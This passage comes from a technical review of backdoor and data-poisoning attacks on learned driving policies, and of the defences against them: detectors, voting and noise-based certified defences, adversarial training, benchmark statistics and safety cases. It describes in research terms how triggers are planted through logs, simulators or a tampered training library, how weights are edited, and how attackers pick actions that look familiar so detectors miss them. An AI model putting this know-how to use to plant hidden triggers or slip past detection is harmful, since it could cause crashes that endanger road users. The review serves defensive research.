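3. When the policy is in use, the detector calculates the model's uncertainty for each new step. A high value suggests that the policy is doing something it doesn't normally do in that situation.

The model needs complete episodes as input, but a detector has to produce a result before the drive ends. PolicyGuard therefore completes the current episode with endings from many recorded ones. It calculates the uncertainty for each version and averages the middle half of the results, so that a few odd endings don't distort the score.

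For driving, this approach has an advantage over the drift score. Braking hard behind a stopped lorry should resemble the recorded driving if the recordings include similar stops, while accelerating towards the lorry should not. The defender can also use PolicyGuard without access to the policy's weights or action probabilities.

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on three Atari games with pixel triggers and four two-player games where an opponent's actions were the trigger. The average AUROC was 0.856 for the pixel triggers and 0.859 for the opponent's actions, but only 0.766 in the ant race. PolicyGuard also worked when the attacker used the conditional rule that had defeated PolicyCleanse, with average AUROCs of 0.868 and 0.878.

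The PolicyGuard paper gives a false-alarm rate only for Q-Inception, a newer pixel attack, on two Atari games. PolicyGuard detected 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, and wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, a car that makes ten decisions a second would get about one false alarm every second. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

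The paper proves that triggered steps have higher uncertainty on average than normal ones, but the proof assumes that the network's summaries of triggered steps lie further from the learned examples, which is close to assuming the result. Traffic triggers can look ordinary, as they did on the ring road, so detection there would depend on whether the planted acceleration looked strange enough.

An attacker who knows about the detector could choose harmful actions that look familiar. Guo and Huang tried this in two games. The backdoor worked only when the poisoning rate exceeded 40%, and above that rate the policy played worse and its uncertainty rose again. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to driving, because the planted actions had to make the policy lose a game, while a single badly timed ordinary action can crash a car.

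An attacker could exploit this with the supplied follower that slows twice and then always yields in training. The planted response is to merge, which a good policy often does. If the recorded drives include similar merges, neither detector is likely to raise an alarm before the follower fails to yield.

False alarms are a problem even at the lower rate in the *BehaviorGuard* tests. Suppose one drive in 100,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 90% of triggered drives but also flags 1% of normal ones. It would raise about 1,100 false alarms for every triggered drive it caught. The car's response to an alarm would therefore have to be safe in normal traffic, which rules out stopping suddenly in a motorway lane.

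### Letting separate policies vote

A developer who has the training data can limit the influence of each recorded drive. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the drives into groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and has the policies vote on every action. A fixed rule assigns each drive to a group using only that drive's contents, so adding or deleting one drive can change only one policy. Fang, Wang and Gong later used a similar vote to protect federated learners.

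Suppose 50 policies vote on what the merging car should do, and 38 choose to brake while 12 choose to accelerate. An attacker who corrupts a braking policy can switch its vote to accelerating, which narrows the margin by two. After 12 switches, braking still wins by 26 votes to 24, but a thirteenth would produce a tie. Braking therefore wins no matter what 12 drives the attacker adds.

The action is safe from only six replaced drives. Replacing a drive removes it from one group and may put the new version in another, so one replacement can corrupt two policies. Wu and colleagues therefore count a replacement as two changes. In general, an action is safe from K changes if its winning margin is greater than 2K.

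This guarantee applies to the particular state in which the policies vote, even if it contains a trigger, and doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like. A car could calculate the margin while driving and switch to a more cautious controller whenever the margin was small.

Even a wide margin doesn't prove that an action is right. The attack on MetaDrive logs would add about 200 drives to a log of 1,000, but a unanimous vote of 50 policies can withstand only 24 added drives. If the poisoned drives spread evenly across the groups, each policy would train on about the same share of poison as a single policy trained on the whole log. The policies might then all learn the backdoor and vote unanimously for the planted left turn. To withstand 200 added drives, the developer would need more than 400 groups with about three drives in each, which is far too few to learn from.

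COPA is one of the few defences of this kind with results from a driving task. Wu and colleagues tested it on two Atari games and on the motorway task in highway-env, where each drive lasted 30 steps. They trained groups of 30 or 50 policies with three RL algorithms. When the policies voted separately at each step, their average reward on clean data was between 27.4 and 29.1.

The team also tried adding up votes from several recent steps, to widen the margin when the policies disagreed. This works when the right action stays the same for a while, as it often does in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. On the motorway task, the right action can change from one step to the next. Combining the votes from four steps cut the reward to between 9.4 and 14.1. A version that chose the number of steps automatically earned a reward between 19.9 and 23.6.

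Voting at each step also often gave the strongest guarantees on the motorway task. C51, which predicts a range of possible returns instead of just the average, had a clear advantage over the other two algorithms there. The policies' individual actions could withstand more poisoning on the motorway than in the Atari game Breakout, but less than in Freeway. A vote can therefore protect some driving decisions, but the experiments didn't include a backdoor triggered by other cars.

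COPA can also guarantee a minimum total reward for a whole drive. It works out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, then follows every resulting sequence. The number of sequences grows very quickly, and the method requires a simulator in which the same action always has the same result, which rules out realistic traffic with unpredictable drivers.

### Guarantees from noisy training

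*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) removed this restriction by using differential privacy, the idea behind DP-SGD. Adding noise during training makes it possible to calculate a limit on how much a given number of altered recordings can change the result. The method also works with continuous actions. The same team planted the Supply-Chain Backdoor in Atari games.

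In one version of their guarantee, a policy trained on poisoned data has an expected total reward of at least

J_poisoned ≥ e^(−ε) · (J_clean − b·δ)

Here b is the highest possible total reward, and ε and δ measure how much the attacker's changes can affect the outcome of training. If δ is negligible and ε is 0.69, the poisoned policy keeps at least half its reward. More noise makes ε smaller for the same amount of poison, but the policy also learns less well.

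In Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half the reward with up to 7.17% of the training trajectories poisoned (70 of 976). The team compares this with 0.008% for COPA, but that would be less than one trajectory out of 976, so the two percentages evidently refer to datasets of different sizes. COPA's reward guarantee also covered only the first 400 steps of a game that normally lasts 2,000.

The guarantees for individual actions allow a more direct comparison, because the team used the same setting for both methods and chose noise levels that gave similar rewards. With the DQN algorithm, the average number of poisoned trajectories that an action could withstand rose from 10.1 under COPA to 58.7 in Freeway, but only from 6.6 to 7.6 in Breakout. The noise lowered the clean reward in Freeway from 20.1 to 16.6.

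The reward guarantee is of limited use for a driving policy because it applies to an environment in which nobody performs the trigger. On MetaDrive's hard map, the policy backdoored with a synchronised pass earned slightly more reward than the clean policy when the trigger was absent, so it would easily meet any such guarantee. The guarantee for individual actions is the relevant one, because it can cover a state that contains the trigger.

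None of the tests involved driving. The theory's guarantee applies only up to the certified amount of poison, so DP-SGD's failure on Chen and colleagues' driving logs doesn't contradict it.

### When false rewards can't succeed

A defender would also like to know whether an attack is possible. The MPI-SWS lectures show that an attacker with full control over rewards can make any policy optimal. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is not true in some linear Markov decision processes, a class in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on features of each state and action.

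Suppose the merging car can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, with accelerations of −1, 0 and +1, and that the reward is a linear function of acceleration. A sloping line is highest at one end, so an attacker using false rewards of this form could teach the car to brake or accelerate, but not to prefer holding its speed over both alternatives.

To test a more complicated case, the team looks for the false rewards that give the attacker's target action the largest possible lead:

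maximise ε, such that Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ ε + Q†(s, a) for every other action a

Q† is the expected return under the false rewards, and π† is the target policy. The condition has to hold in every state the target policy reaches. The false rewards must stay within a size limit and leave the reward for the target action unchanged, so the attacker changes no rewards once the learner follows the target policy.

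If the largest ε is positive, the attack is possible, and the average amount of tampering per drive falls towards zero as training continues. If it is zero or negative, the environment is intrinsically robust, and against at least one standard learning algorithm the attacker would have to keep tampering at a rate that does not fall towards zero. The optimisation problem is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve efficiently when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

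The team tested these predictions on three simulated control tasks, none involving traffic. They first trained a network to describe each task in approximately linear terms, then attacked the resulting versions. The learner adopted the attacker's behaviour 97% to 100% of the time in versions classed as vulnerable, while the attack failed 88% to 93% of the time in those classed as robust.

Two training runs on the same task could give different verdicts, because each learns a different description of the task. A verdict applies only to that description and doesn't guarantee anything about the original task. In the merging example, the protection would disappear if the car used a neural network that could represent a reward that peaks in the middle. The analysis also covers only false rewards, so it doesn't rule out attacks through supplied traffic or a tampered simulator.

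### Training against disturbances

A developer might hope to remove a backdoor through adversarial training, in which the policy learns to cope with a second program designed to make it fail. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes CARRL, which applies this method to an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in SUMO.

The driving policy takes in 26 numbers describing its own motion and up to six nearby vehicles, then chooses an acceleration. The adversary can slightly alter these numbers on up to five of the 30 steps in a drive. It is rewarded only for causing a crash, so it learns to wait for dangerous moments. The driving policy trains on as many altered steps as normal ones, and a constraint keeps its choices similar whether or not the adversary has altered the numbers.

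The table shows collision rates for CARRL, ordinary PPO and SAC-Lag, which was the best of the other methods in all three disturbed tests.

| Size of disturbance | PPO | SAC-Lag | CARRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.67% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 82.17% | 31.83% | 3.67% |
| 0.05 | 87.33% | 50.50% | 4.40% |
| 0.07 | 90.00% | 61.33% | 38.67% |

CARRL also drove more slowly than PPO without disturbances, averaging 11.0 m/s compared with 13.0 m/s. Its protection weakened sharply at the largest disturbance, which suggests that a policy hardened against one range of disturbances may perform poorly outside that range.

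This is a good defence against small sensor errors and test-time attacks, but it can miss a backdoor because the constraint applies only to disturbances that the adversary produces in training. If a backdoor responds to one car passing on each side, slightly altering the speeds in other traffic won't necessarily reveal it. The policy can learn to handle every disturbance it meets in training and still keep its response to the trigger.

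An adversary that controlled the other cars might do better. Performing the trigger would be an easy way to cause crashes, and the penalties for crashing could teach the policy to stop responding to the trigger. But the adversary would first have to discover the trigger by chance, and a trigger that depends on several precise movements gives it few clues. Wei and colleagues studied altered observations and unfamiliar driving conditions, not poisoning, so their results don't show that adversarial training removes a trigger the defender has never seen.

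### The defences compared

| Defence | Access needed | Triggers covered | Evidence in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | The policy and its value network, plus an environment for retraining | Pixel patches and opponents' actions | None in the *BehaviorGuard* comparison |
| *BehaviorGuard* | Action probabilities and records of normal runs | Pixel patches, timed sequences, and actions by opponents or teammates | None |
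| PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang) | States, actions and an environment without triggers | Pixel patches and opponents' actions | None |
| COPA (Wu and colleagues) | The training log and enough computing power to train many policies | Any trigger, if the vote's margin is wide enough for the number of altered drives | Guarantees and clean rewards on a motorway task, with no traffic trigger |
| Noisy training (Liu and colleagues) | The training log and control of training | Any trigger, in states where the guarantee for individual actions holds | None |
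| Test for reward attacks (Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues) | A linear description of the task and the attacker's target policy | Doesn't look for triggers, but can rule out some reward attacks | None |
| CARRL (Wei and colleagues) | Control of training and a simulator | None shown, only small changes to observations | Collision rates at a left turn, with no backdoor |

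## How the weakness is measured in driving simulators

Published success rates for these attacks range from about 30% to 100%, but they don't show which attack is the most dangerous because the experiments differed in their simulators, the access given to attackers and what counted as harm. The table lists one experiment for each of the five entry points.

| Experiment | Simulator or game | Learners | Attacker's access | Poisoning rate | Measure of harm | Measure of clean performance | Test runs |
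|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Sarkar and colleagues | SUMO ring road | 1 | The whole training job | About 1% of samples | Crash into the attacker's car | Total reward | 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | MetaDrive | 1 | Recorded drives | 10%, plus as many near misses | Drive not completed safely | Reward and failed drives | 100 |
| Liu and colleagues | Three Atari games | 1 | An opponent's moves | 3% chance of starting a trigger at each step of normal play | Planted moves made, and score lost | Score against a normal opponent | 1,000 |
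| *Beware Untrusted Simulators* | Robot crossroads in PyBullet | 1 | The simulator | 1% of steps with triggers, 2.3% with random actions | Action close to the target | Return | 100, with 5 training seeds |
| Zhang and colleagues | HighwayDT motorway | 10 | Updates from 2 learners | 20% of learners | Collision | The same measure, as the attack has no trigger | Over 50,000 |

None of the five experiments tested an attack on large-scale self-play, where dozens of vehicles learn on the same road. The crossroads experiment used two small robots, and the Atari games involve no driving. Only HighwayDT had more than one learner, and its ten learners practised in separate copies of the motorway.

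A small number of test runs leaves the attack's true success rate uncertain. On the ring road, the attack worked in all 20 runs, but a backdoor with a true success rate of 86% would do the same in about 5% of such 20-run tests. More runs reduce this uncertainty, but only for the one trained network being tested. To learn how often poisoning produces such a network, researchers have to repeat the training with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of events.

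In the crossroads experiment, performance without the trigger varied widely between seeds under the older SleeperNets attack. A team that trained only one policy might have reported a well-hidden backdoor or a robot that could barely drive, depending on the seed.

### What counts as success

Measures differ partly because attackers have different goals. Demontis and colleagues distinguish attackers who want to lower the victim's return from those who want to bring about a particular state, teach a target policy or plant a backdoor. A high rate of planted actions is of little use to an attacker who wants a crash if those actions harm nobody.

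Suppose a backdoor is meant to make a car brake hard when the trigger appears, and a team tests it in 100 drives. The car brakes hard in 90 of them. In 12 drives the car behind hits it, and in another 18 the backdoored car never reaches its destination. Its average reward falls by 20%, from 300 to 240. The attack's success rate is 90% if the team counts planted actions, 30% if it counts failed drives, and 12% if it counts collisions.

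Even two teams that count planted actions can score the same policy differently. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* scores one action at a time. At the crossroads, an action counted if both wheel speeds, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, were within 0.2 of the target. In their main Atari tests, Liu and colleagues required four planted moves in a row. A policy that makes each planted move 90% of the time, independently of the others, would score 90% on single actions but 66% on sequences of four.

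In Liu and colleagues' Surround test, the victim made the planted sequence 83.2% of the time after a trigger, compared with a baseline of 0.7% against a normal opponent, so ordinary play explains almost none of the attack's success.

A failure rate is harder to interpret without such a baseline. For the brake-and-overtake trigger on MetaDrive's hard map, the poisoned policy failed in 56% of drives with the trigger and 21% without it. The clean policy failed in 18% without the trigger, but its failure rate in the trigger traffic is missing from Chen and colleagues' results. If that rate is x, the backdoor's own effect in percentage points is

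(56 − 21) − (x − 18)

If the clean policy also fails 18% of the time among the attackers' cars, the backdoor adds 35 percentage points to the failure rate. If a car braking suddenly nearby raises the clean policy's failure rate to 40%, the backdoor adds only 13 points.

Percentages of lost reward have a different problem, because they depend on where zero is set on the reward scale. In one of Liu and colleagues' Surround tests, the victim's average return fell from 6.4 when the opponent spent 10% of its steps on triggers to −2.2 when it spent 30%, a fall of 134%. Giving every player 10 extra points at the end of the game wouldn't change how anyone played, but the same fall would then be 52%.

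Collisions are closest to the harm that people care about, but their number depends on who happens to be nearby when the trigger appears.

Comparisons between attacks are safer when one team tests them under the same definition, as Liu and colleagues did with their own attack and BackdooRL in Boxing. The 91.3% they measured for their own attack can't be ranked against the 92.3% at the robot crossroads or the 100% of failed drives in MetaDrive.

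### Would 33 failures in 100 drives raise an alarm?

Researchers also disagree about what makes a backdoor stealthy. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* defines stealth as a small difference in expected return between the poisoned policy and a clean one trained with the same algorithm. Liu and colleagues mainly ask whether the training curves look plausible to a developer. Neither definition requires the number of crashes to stay the same.

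The MetaDrive results allow a simple test of stealth. On the hard map, the clean policy failed in 18 of 100 drives. The policy poisoned with the synchronised pass failed in 33 of 100, with no trigger present. If both policies really had the same failure rate, the best estimate of it would be 51 out of 200, or 25.5%. The difference between them, measured in standard errors, is

z = (0.33 − 0.18) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.43

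A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. That looks like good evidence that the poisoned policy drives worse, and a developer who saw it might well investigate.

But this is the largest increase among nine comparisons, since Chen and colleagues tested three triggers on each of three maps. With nine independent comparisons, at least one would be this extreme about 13% of the time even if poisoning did no harm. The usual correction for nine comparisons raises the required z from 1.96 to 2.77, which this result doesn't reach. Neither policy ever failed on the easy map, so arguably only six comparisons count, but the result also falls short of the 2.64 required for six.

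The other comparisons don't show a consistent pattern either. The three poisoned policies on the medium map failed in 70 of 300 drives (23.3%), compared with 23% for the clean policy. On the hard map, they failed in 83 of 300 (27.7%), compared with 18%. The hard-map difference has a z of 1.93, just below the usual significance threshold for a single test.

A much more striking result elsewhere in the paper is for the BCQ algorithm on the hard map, where the clean policy never failed and the poisoned one failed in 37 of 100 drives without a trigger. The difference has a z of 6.7, which would still be significant after any reasonable correction. The clean result looks odd, though, because the same algorithm failed 22% of the time on the medium map, and its clean reward on the hard map was lower than that of CoptiDICE, which failed 18% of the time. If the zero is correct, anyone who compared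 the poisoned policy with a clean one would have caught this backdoor at once.

The calculation also treats the two networks as fixed. It can show that these two policies differ, but not that poisoning caused the difference, because two training runs without poisoning also produce different policies. If the failure rates of policies trained without poisoning had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, including this variation would lower the z for the 15-point gap to about 1.6. Chen and colleagues don't report how much their results varied between training runs, and in their conference checklist they marked statistical significance as not applicable.

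The bigger problem for a developer is that it may have no trusted clean policy for comparison. A company that unknowingly buys a poisoned log, trains a policy on it and sees the policy fail 33 times in 100 may decide that the map is difficult. It could train another policy on a different supplier's recordings, but a difference in failure rate might come from the roads, the drivers or the sensors.

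If the developer does have a trusted policy, they can easily improve the test by running more drives. About 270 drives with each policy would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 18% and 33%, even after correcting for nine comparisons. With 1,000 drives each, the expected z-score would be nearly 8.

Small tests also make it too easy to say that a backdoor is hidden. On the easy map, the poisoned policies had no failures in 100 drives, but a policy that failed in 3% of drives, far too often for a road car, would produce that result about one time in 20.

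Average rewards can also hide failures of this size. At the robot crossroads, poisoning lowered the return by about 12 points, or 5%, when no trigger was present. The robot scored about 300 points less for a crash than for a safe crossing, so if extra crashes caused the whole loss, poisoning added about one crash per 26 crossings. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* doesn't break the loss down, so some or all of it may have come from slower driving.

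### What driving benchmarks score

Most driving benchmarks measure ordinary competence. In an evaluation published in October 2026, for example, Marvi and colleagues trained policies in PufferDrive and tested them on 10,000 Waymo maps not seen in training. The policy controlled up to 32 vehicles on each map and about 113,000 in total. They repeated the training with four seeds and reported averages and standard deviations.

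Researchers who compared their method with ordinary self-play recorded how often vehicles reached their goals, collided, left the road or failed to finish. Their main score is the share of vehicles that reached the goal without a collision, which was 99.41% for their method and 99.29% for ordinary self-play. They acknowledge that a high-scoring policy may still break rules about lane-keeping or right of way, because its reward doesn't include those rules.

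The published success and collision rates must be shares of different totals, and the team doesn't explain which. If 99.41% of vehicles reached the goal without colliding, at most 0.59% can have collided, yet the reported collision rate is 2.25%. On nuPlan, the same method has a success rate of 99.12% and a collision rate of 9.53%. A poisoning study that used these measures would have to define them first.

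This evaluation is much larger than any of the backdoor tests, but it would almost certainly miss a traffic trigger. PufferDrive scenes last 9.1 seconds in *Comfort by Construction* (2026). If Marvi and colleagues' scenes are the same length, their 113,000 vehicles drove for at most 286 hours in total. At the earlier estimate of one synchronised pass every 38 hours, the MetaDrive trigger would occur about seven times in that time.

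Even if all those triggers caused crashes, the backdoor would add seven collisions to roughly 2,500, a count that varies by almost 200 from one training run to the next. The trigger might not fit into the scenes, because Chen and colleagues allowed ten seconds for the manoeuvre when they searched for it in real traffic.

Marvi and colleagues also measure how uncertain the policy is. In the tenth of cases where it was most uncertain, the combined rate of collisions, leaving the road and not finishing was 15.0%, compared with 1.0% where it was least uncertain. Measuring uncertainty could help a developer find difficult scenes to test, but it may not help to find a backdoor, because a policy trained on many examples of the trigger could be quite certain about the planted action.

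Other benchmarks put more emphasis on interaction. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that nuPlan's widely used Val14 test is too easy, since a planner can get a competitive score by following its lane and checking for collisions. Their own benchmark, BehaviorBench, includes 1,000 Waymo scenes with dense traffic, merges and other conflicts. It gives each drive the score

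S = (1 − at-fault collision) × (1 − left the road) × (reached goal) × (0.2·comfort + 0.5·alignment + 0.3·centring)

The first three factors are each 0 or 1, so any serious failure reduces the score to zero. The last factor measures how smoothly the car drove and how well it followed its lane and stayed near the middle. Because only at-fault collisions count, a crash caused by a planted emergency stop might not count if the driver behind is at fault under the rules. The car would still score zero if the crash kept it from reaching its goal.

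BehaviorBench also varies the other drivers, which can follow rules, replay recordings or run learned policies with cautious, normal or aggressive settings. A self-play policy scored 59.5 out of 100 among cars running the same kind of policy, but 38.8 among replayed human drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that such policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. A rule-based planner also fell, from 29.1 to 20.6, so part of the self-play policy's drop probably comes from replayed cars not reacting, which slightly weakens the evidence for overfitting.

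A clean score in a poisoning test is meaningful only if the researchers say which traffic they used, because a policy could easily lose more points from a change of traffic than from poisoning.

CARLA's driving score combines the share of the route completed with a penalty for infractions, so policies that drive very differently can get similar scores. One of Sisask and colleagues' policies completed an average of 56% of each route and scored 30, while another completed 84% but scored 29 because its infractions were more serious or more frequent.

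Even the number of infractions can mislead. The team watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them the car had no need to give way to anyone, and in 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. Only the remaining 14% were dangerous. The score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so a planted fault could go unnoticed among harmless violations.

Some researchers also score realism. In *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) measure robustness and also compare simulated vehicles' positions with those in recorded traffic, which helps show whether simulated drivers resemble real ones. But if the recordings don't contain the trigger, they provide no human response to compare with the planted response.

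None of the five attacks in the table ran on GPUDrive, PufferDrive, Waymax or nuPlan. Marvi and colleagues didn't test a poisoned policy, and BehaviorBench's traffic doesn't include a driver that performs a trigger. Adding one would be fairly easy, because BehaviorBench already lets one policy drive while a separate model controls the surrounding cars.

### What a sound test would report

A useful report on a poisoning attack against a driving policy would include:

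- The attacker's access, before and after training. Liu and colleagues compare seven attacks in this way and separate the ability to read information from the ability to change it.
- The poisoning rate, its unit and everything else the attacker changed, such as added near misses or random actions.
- Results from several training seeds, for both clean and poisoned policies, with the variation between them.
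- Closed-loop results for the clean and poisoned policies, each with and without the trigger. Running all four tests from the same starting scenes would remove some of the noise.
- Responses to near-miss triggers that the attacker didn't use in training, including some very close to the real one. A backdoor that fires for half of all overtaking cars is much easier to find than one that needs an exact formation.
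- How often the trigger occurs by chance in real traffic, preferably per hour of driving. A rate per passing event has to be combined with a guess about how often cars pass.
- Harm to other vehicles, including crashes that don't involve the poisoned car.

The last item requires a change to the usual simulator settings. In the set-ups that *Comfort by Construction* and Distelzweig and colleagues describe, the simulator removes a vehicle as soon as it collides. The cars behind never have to avoid the wreck, so a planted emergency stop that would cause a pile-up on a motorway might count as one collision. A poisoning test should leave crashed vehicles in place and keep the simulation running long enough to capture any further collisions.

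None of the five experiments meets every criterion on the list. Chen and colleagues come closest on the trigger, because they test near misses and estimate how often each formation occurs by chance, but they don't report variation between seeds. The robot crossroads experiment has five seeds but no near-miss test and no result for a clean policy that sees the trigger. Harm to others is clearest in the ring-road study, where the attacker's second aim was to bring back a traffic jam.

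Computing time is no longer a good reason to train only one policy. Each of Marvi and colleagues' training runs took about nine hours on one fairly modest graphics processor, so ten clean and ten poisoned runs would take about seven and a half days. With 1,000 test drives per policy and the same 5-point variation between runs as before, the difference between 18% and 33% would be more than six standard errors.

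## What this means for showing that a learned driving policy is safe

Developers usually support a safety claim with a long record of clean driving. Although that record is good evidence about ordinary faults, it is very poor evidence about backdoors, because an attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary driving.

### What 10,000 clean drives can prove

Suppose a policy completes 10,000 simulated drives without a failure. If its true failure rate per drive is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that, but only in traffic like that in the tests.

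Suppose the policy has a backdoor whose trigger appears by chance in one drive in 100 million. A developer who runs 10,000 drives has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering the trigger at least once, and would need about 300 million drives to raise that chance to 95%.

The overall failure rate has two parts:

P(failure) = P(trigger) · P(failure | trigger) + P(no trigger) · P(failure | no trigger)

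The tests limit only the total probability of failure. If the trigger always causes a crash but appears by chance once in 100 million drives, it adds almost nothing to that total, and the policy is as safe as the tests suggest until somebody attacks it. An attacker who drives up to the car and performs the trigger raises P(trigger) to 1 for that drive. The probability of failure is then P(failure | trigger), and 10,000 test drives without the trigger put no limit on it.

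Thirty safe drives with the trigger present would be far more useful than drives without it, because they would show with 95% confidence that the trigger causes a failure less than 10% of the time. But the developer doesn't know what the trigger is.

Real mileage has the same problem on a larger scale. Waymo reported more than 200 million driverless miles in 2026. A trigger with a 1 in 100 million chance of occurring per mile would have had about an 86% chance of appearing in that distance, though on a public road. If the attacker picked a trigger 100 times rarer, the probability would fall to 2%. A company also builds up such a total over many software versions, so only the latest miles test a backdoor planted in the latest version. Gigaflow's 3 million km between incidents is even weaker evidence, because every other driver was a copy of the policy and may never have performed the manoeuvre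 that triggers the backdoor.

Mileage does catch badly chosen triggers, such as the synchronised pass from the MetaDrive experiments, which a fleet would soon run into.

### Evidence about how the policy was made

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To cover backdoors, it must also support the claim that nobody could have planted one or the claim that a planted action couldn't do much harm. The table shows how far three kinds of evidence about training support the first claim at each entry point.

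| Evidence | Whole training job | Logs | Other drivers | Simulator | Fellow learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded origins | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Weak |
| Reproducible training | Good, if the contractor shares its inputs | None | None | None | None |
| Retraining from separate sources | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good, with different learners |

Recording origins means noting the source, version and date of every log, supplied driver, simulator and world model, and a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. For a world model, the record must also cover its training data. Hashes make it possible to detect tampering with a dataset after its publisher releases it. When a source turns out to be bad, the records also show which policies to withdraw.

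File hashes don't expose a publisher who poisoned the data before releasing it, because a poisoned file also has a valid hash. An online traffic service provides no file to hash, and its owner can change the model between simulation steps. The developer can only save the movements that the service returned. In federated learning, a signature proves which car sent an update but not that the update is free of poisoning. A contractor who runs the whole training job also writes the records, and so could falsify them.

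Reproducible training lets the customer check that contractor's work. The contractor hands over its inputs, code and random seeds, and someone else repeats the training to see whether it produces the same policy. If the attacker in the ring-road experiment had declared the 80,000 clean samples but left out the 800 poisoned ones, the repeat run would have produced a controller that braked.

An exact match between the original and retrained policies is hard to achieve, because parallel processors can add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences grow over millions of updates. If the two policies differ slightly, the customer has to judge whether tampering caused the difference, which again requires testing. Reproduction also gives no protection against poison in the declared inputs, because it produces the same backdoor again.

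### A library that poisons every retraining

Training a new policy from scratch removes any backdoor stored in the old weights, but not one that comes from the training software. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates such an attack, called TrojanentRL. It replaces the rollout buffer, the part of the program that stores a learner's recent observations, actions and rewards until the next update. Developers often take this part from a public library and rarely read its code.

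The tampered buffer checks each stored image for a white pixel in the corner. If it finds one, it alters the observation and the reward so that the policy learns the response the attacker chose. The developer's own code and network design are unchanged. Anyone who trains with the library gets a backdoored policy, even with a new architecture and new starting weights.

Vyas and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games but not on a driving task. When the trigger appeared, the policies chose the attacker's action 97% to 100% of the time in three games but only 23% to 31% of the time in the other three. Even in those three, the trigger cut the score by 41% to 78%. Without the trigger, the policies kept between 76% and 100% of a clean policy's score, so a developer might have noticed the ones that lost the most. An older attack that requires access to the training code succeeded only 27%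 to 33% of the time in the three games where this attack was weakest, which suggests that the poisoning method limits success there, rather than its place in the buffer.

The claim that the backdoor survives full retraining is a deduction from how the attack works, and it assumes that the developer reuses the same copy of the library. Retraining with a clean copy should produce a clean policy. A reviewer who reads the code could also spot a buffer that checks for a pixel pattern. For a driving policy, the buffer would be a convenient place for an attack because it already holds a sequence of observations, which a program needs to recognise a manoeuvre.

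This attack gives an outsider some of the power of a contractor who runs the whole training job. A developer who records where the logs and the simulator came from, but not where the software libraries came from, would miss it.

The same paper describes a second attack, InfrectroRL, which needs no training. The attacker edits a few weights in a finished policy so that one neuron in each layer passes on a signal when the trigger is present. The edited policies took the attacker's action more than 99% of the time in all six games. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the edited policy still averaged −19.9 with the trigger after a developer applied the BIRD defence, while a policy backdoored by the older method averaged 20.0. Even a perfect record of training therefore doesn't protect against someone swapping the policy file afterwards. The hash has to cover the final weights, and the car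 should check it before loading them.

### Retraining from separate sources

A stronger test is to train a second policy using different logs, drivers, simulators and software. An attacker who compromised one supplier would then affect only one of the two policies. Separate supply chains can protect against a tampered simulator or a bad library, which COPA can't do because its voting policies all learn from parts of the same log.

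Comparing the policies in ordinary tests won't help much, because the tests would still have to include the trigger. The comparison is more useful if both policies run in the car. When the trigger appears, one policy will select acceleration and the other braking, and the car can switch to a cautious controller even if nobody knows what the trigger was. But two policies without a backdoor often disagree too. One may take a gap that the other leaves, and a car that slowed down at every such disagreement would be a nuisance in traffic. The comparison should probably count only disagreements where one policy predicts that the other's plan would lead to a collision.

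The protection also depends on how separate the sources are. Suppose each of two supply chains has a 1% chance of containing a particular attacker's backdoor. If the chances are independent, both chains contain it in 1 case in 10,000. If both chains use a library that has a 0.5% chance of carrying the backdoor, the chance that both contain it is at least 1 in 200, which is 50 times as high. Separation is difficult in this field because many groups use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and the same few simulators.

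Some planted behaviour might still appear in both policies. The first policy learned from the supplied follower to merge when a follower slows twice, and a second policy trained among realistic drivers may learn to do the same.

### A safety layer that can overrule the policy

A separate safety layer that can override the policy, for instance by braking, covers all five entry points because it can stop a dangerous command from reaching the wheels regardless of how the command got into the policy.

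The ring-road crash shows how quickly the layer would have to act. The automated car was 2.17 metres behind the attacker and closing at 1.76 m/s when it began to accelerate at 0.78 m/s². If the attacker held a steady speed, the layer would have had to take over within 0.65 seconds if it braked at 3 m/s², about as hard as the clean controller did, or within 0.86 seconds if it made an emergency stop at 8 m/s². A simple rule based on distance and closing speed could act within either time. A layer with a good map should also stop a car from swerving off the road, one of the planted responses in MetaDrive.

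Planted braking is harder to block because a safety layer also brakes suddenly when it detects danger. A layer that blocked sudden braking would sometimes block a genuine emergency stop. The ring-road congestion attack needed only moderate braking and broke no obvious rule. Merging in front of a follower that has signalled it will yield is also normal driving. To prevent a crash when the follower does not yield, the layer would have to assume that followers never do, and the car might then wait on the slip road for a very long time.

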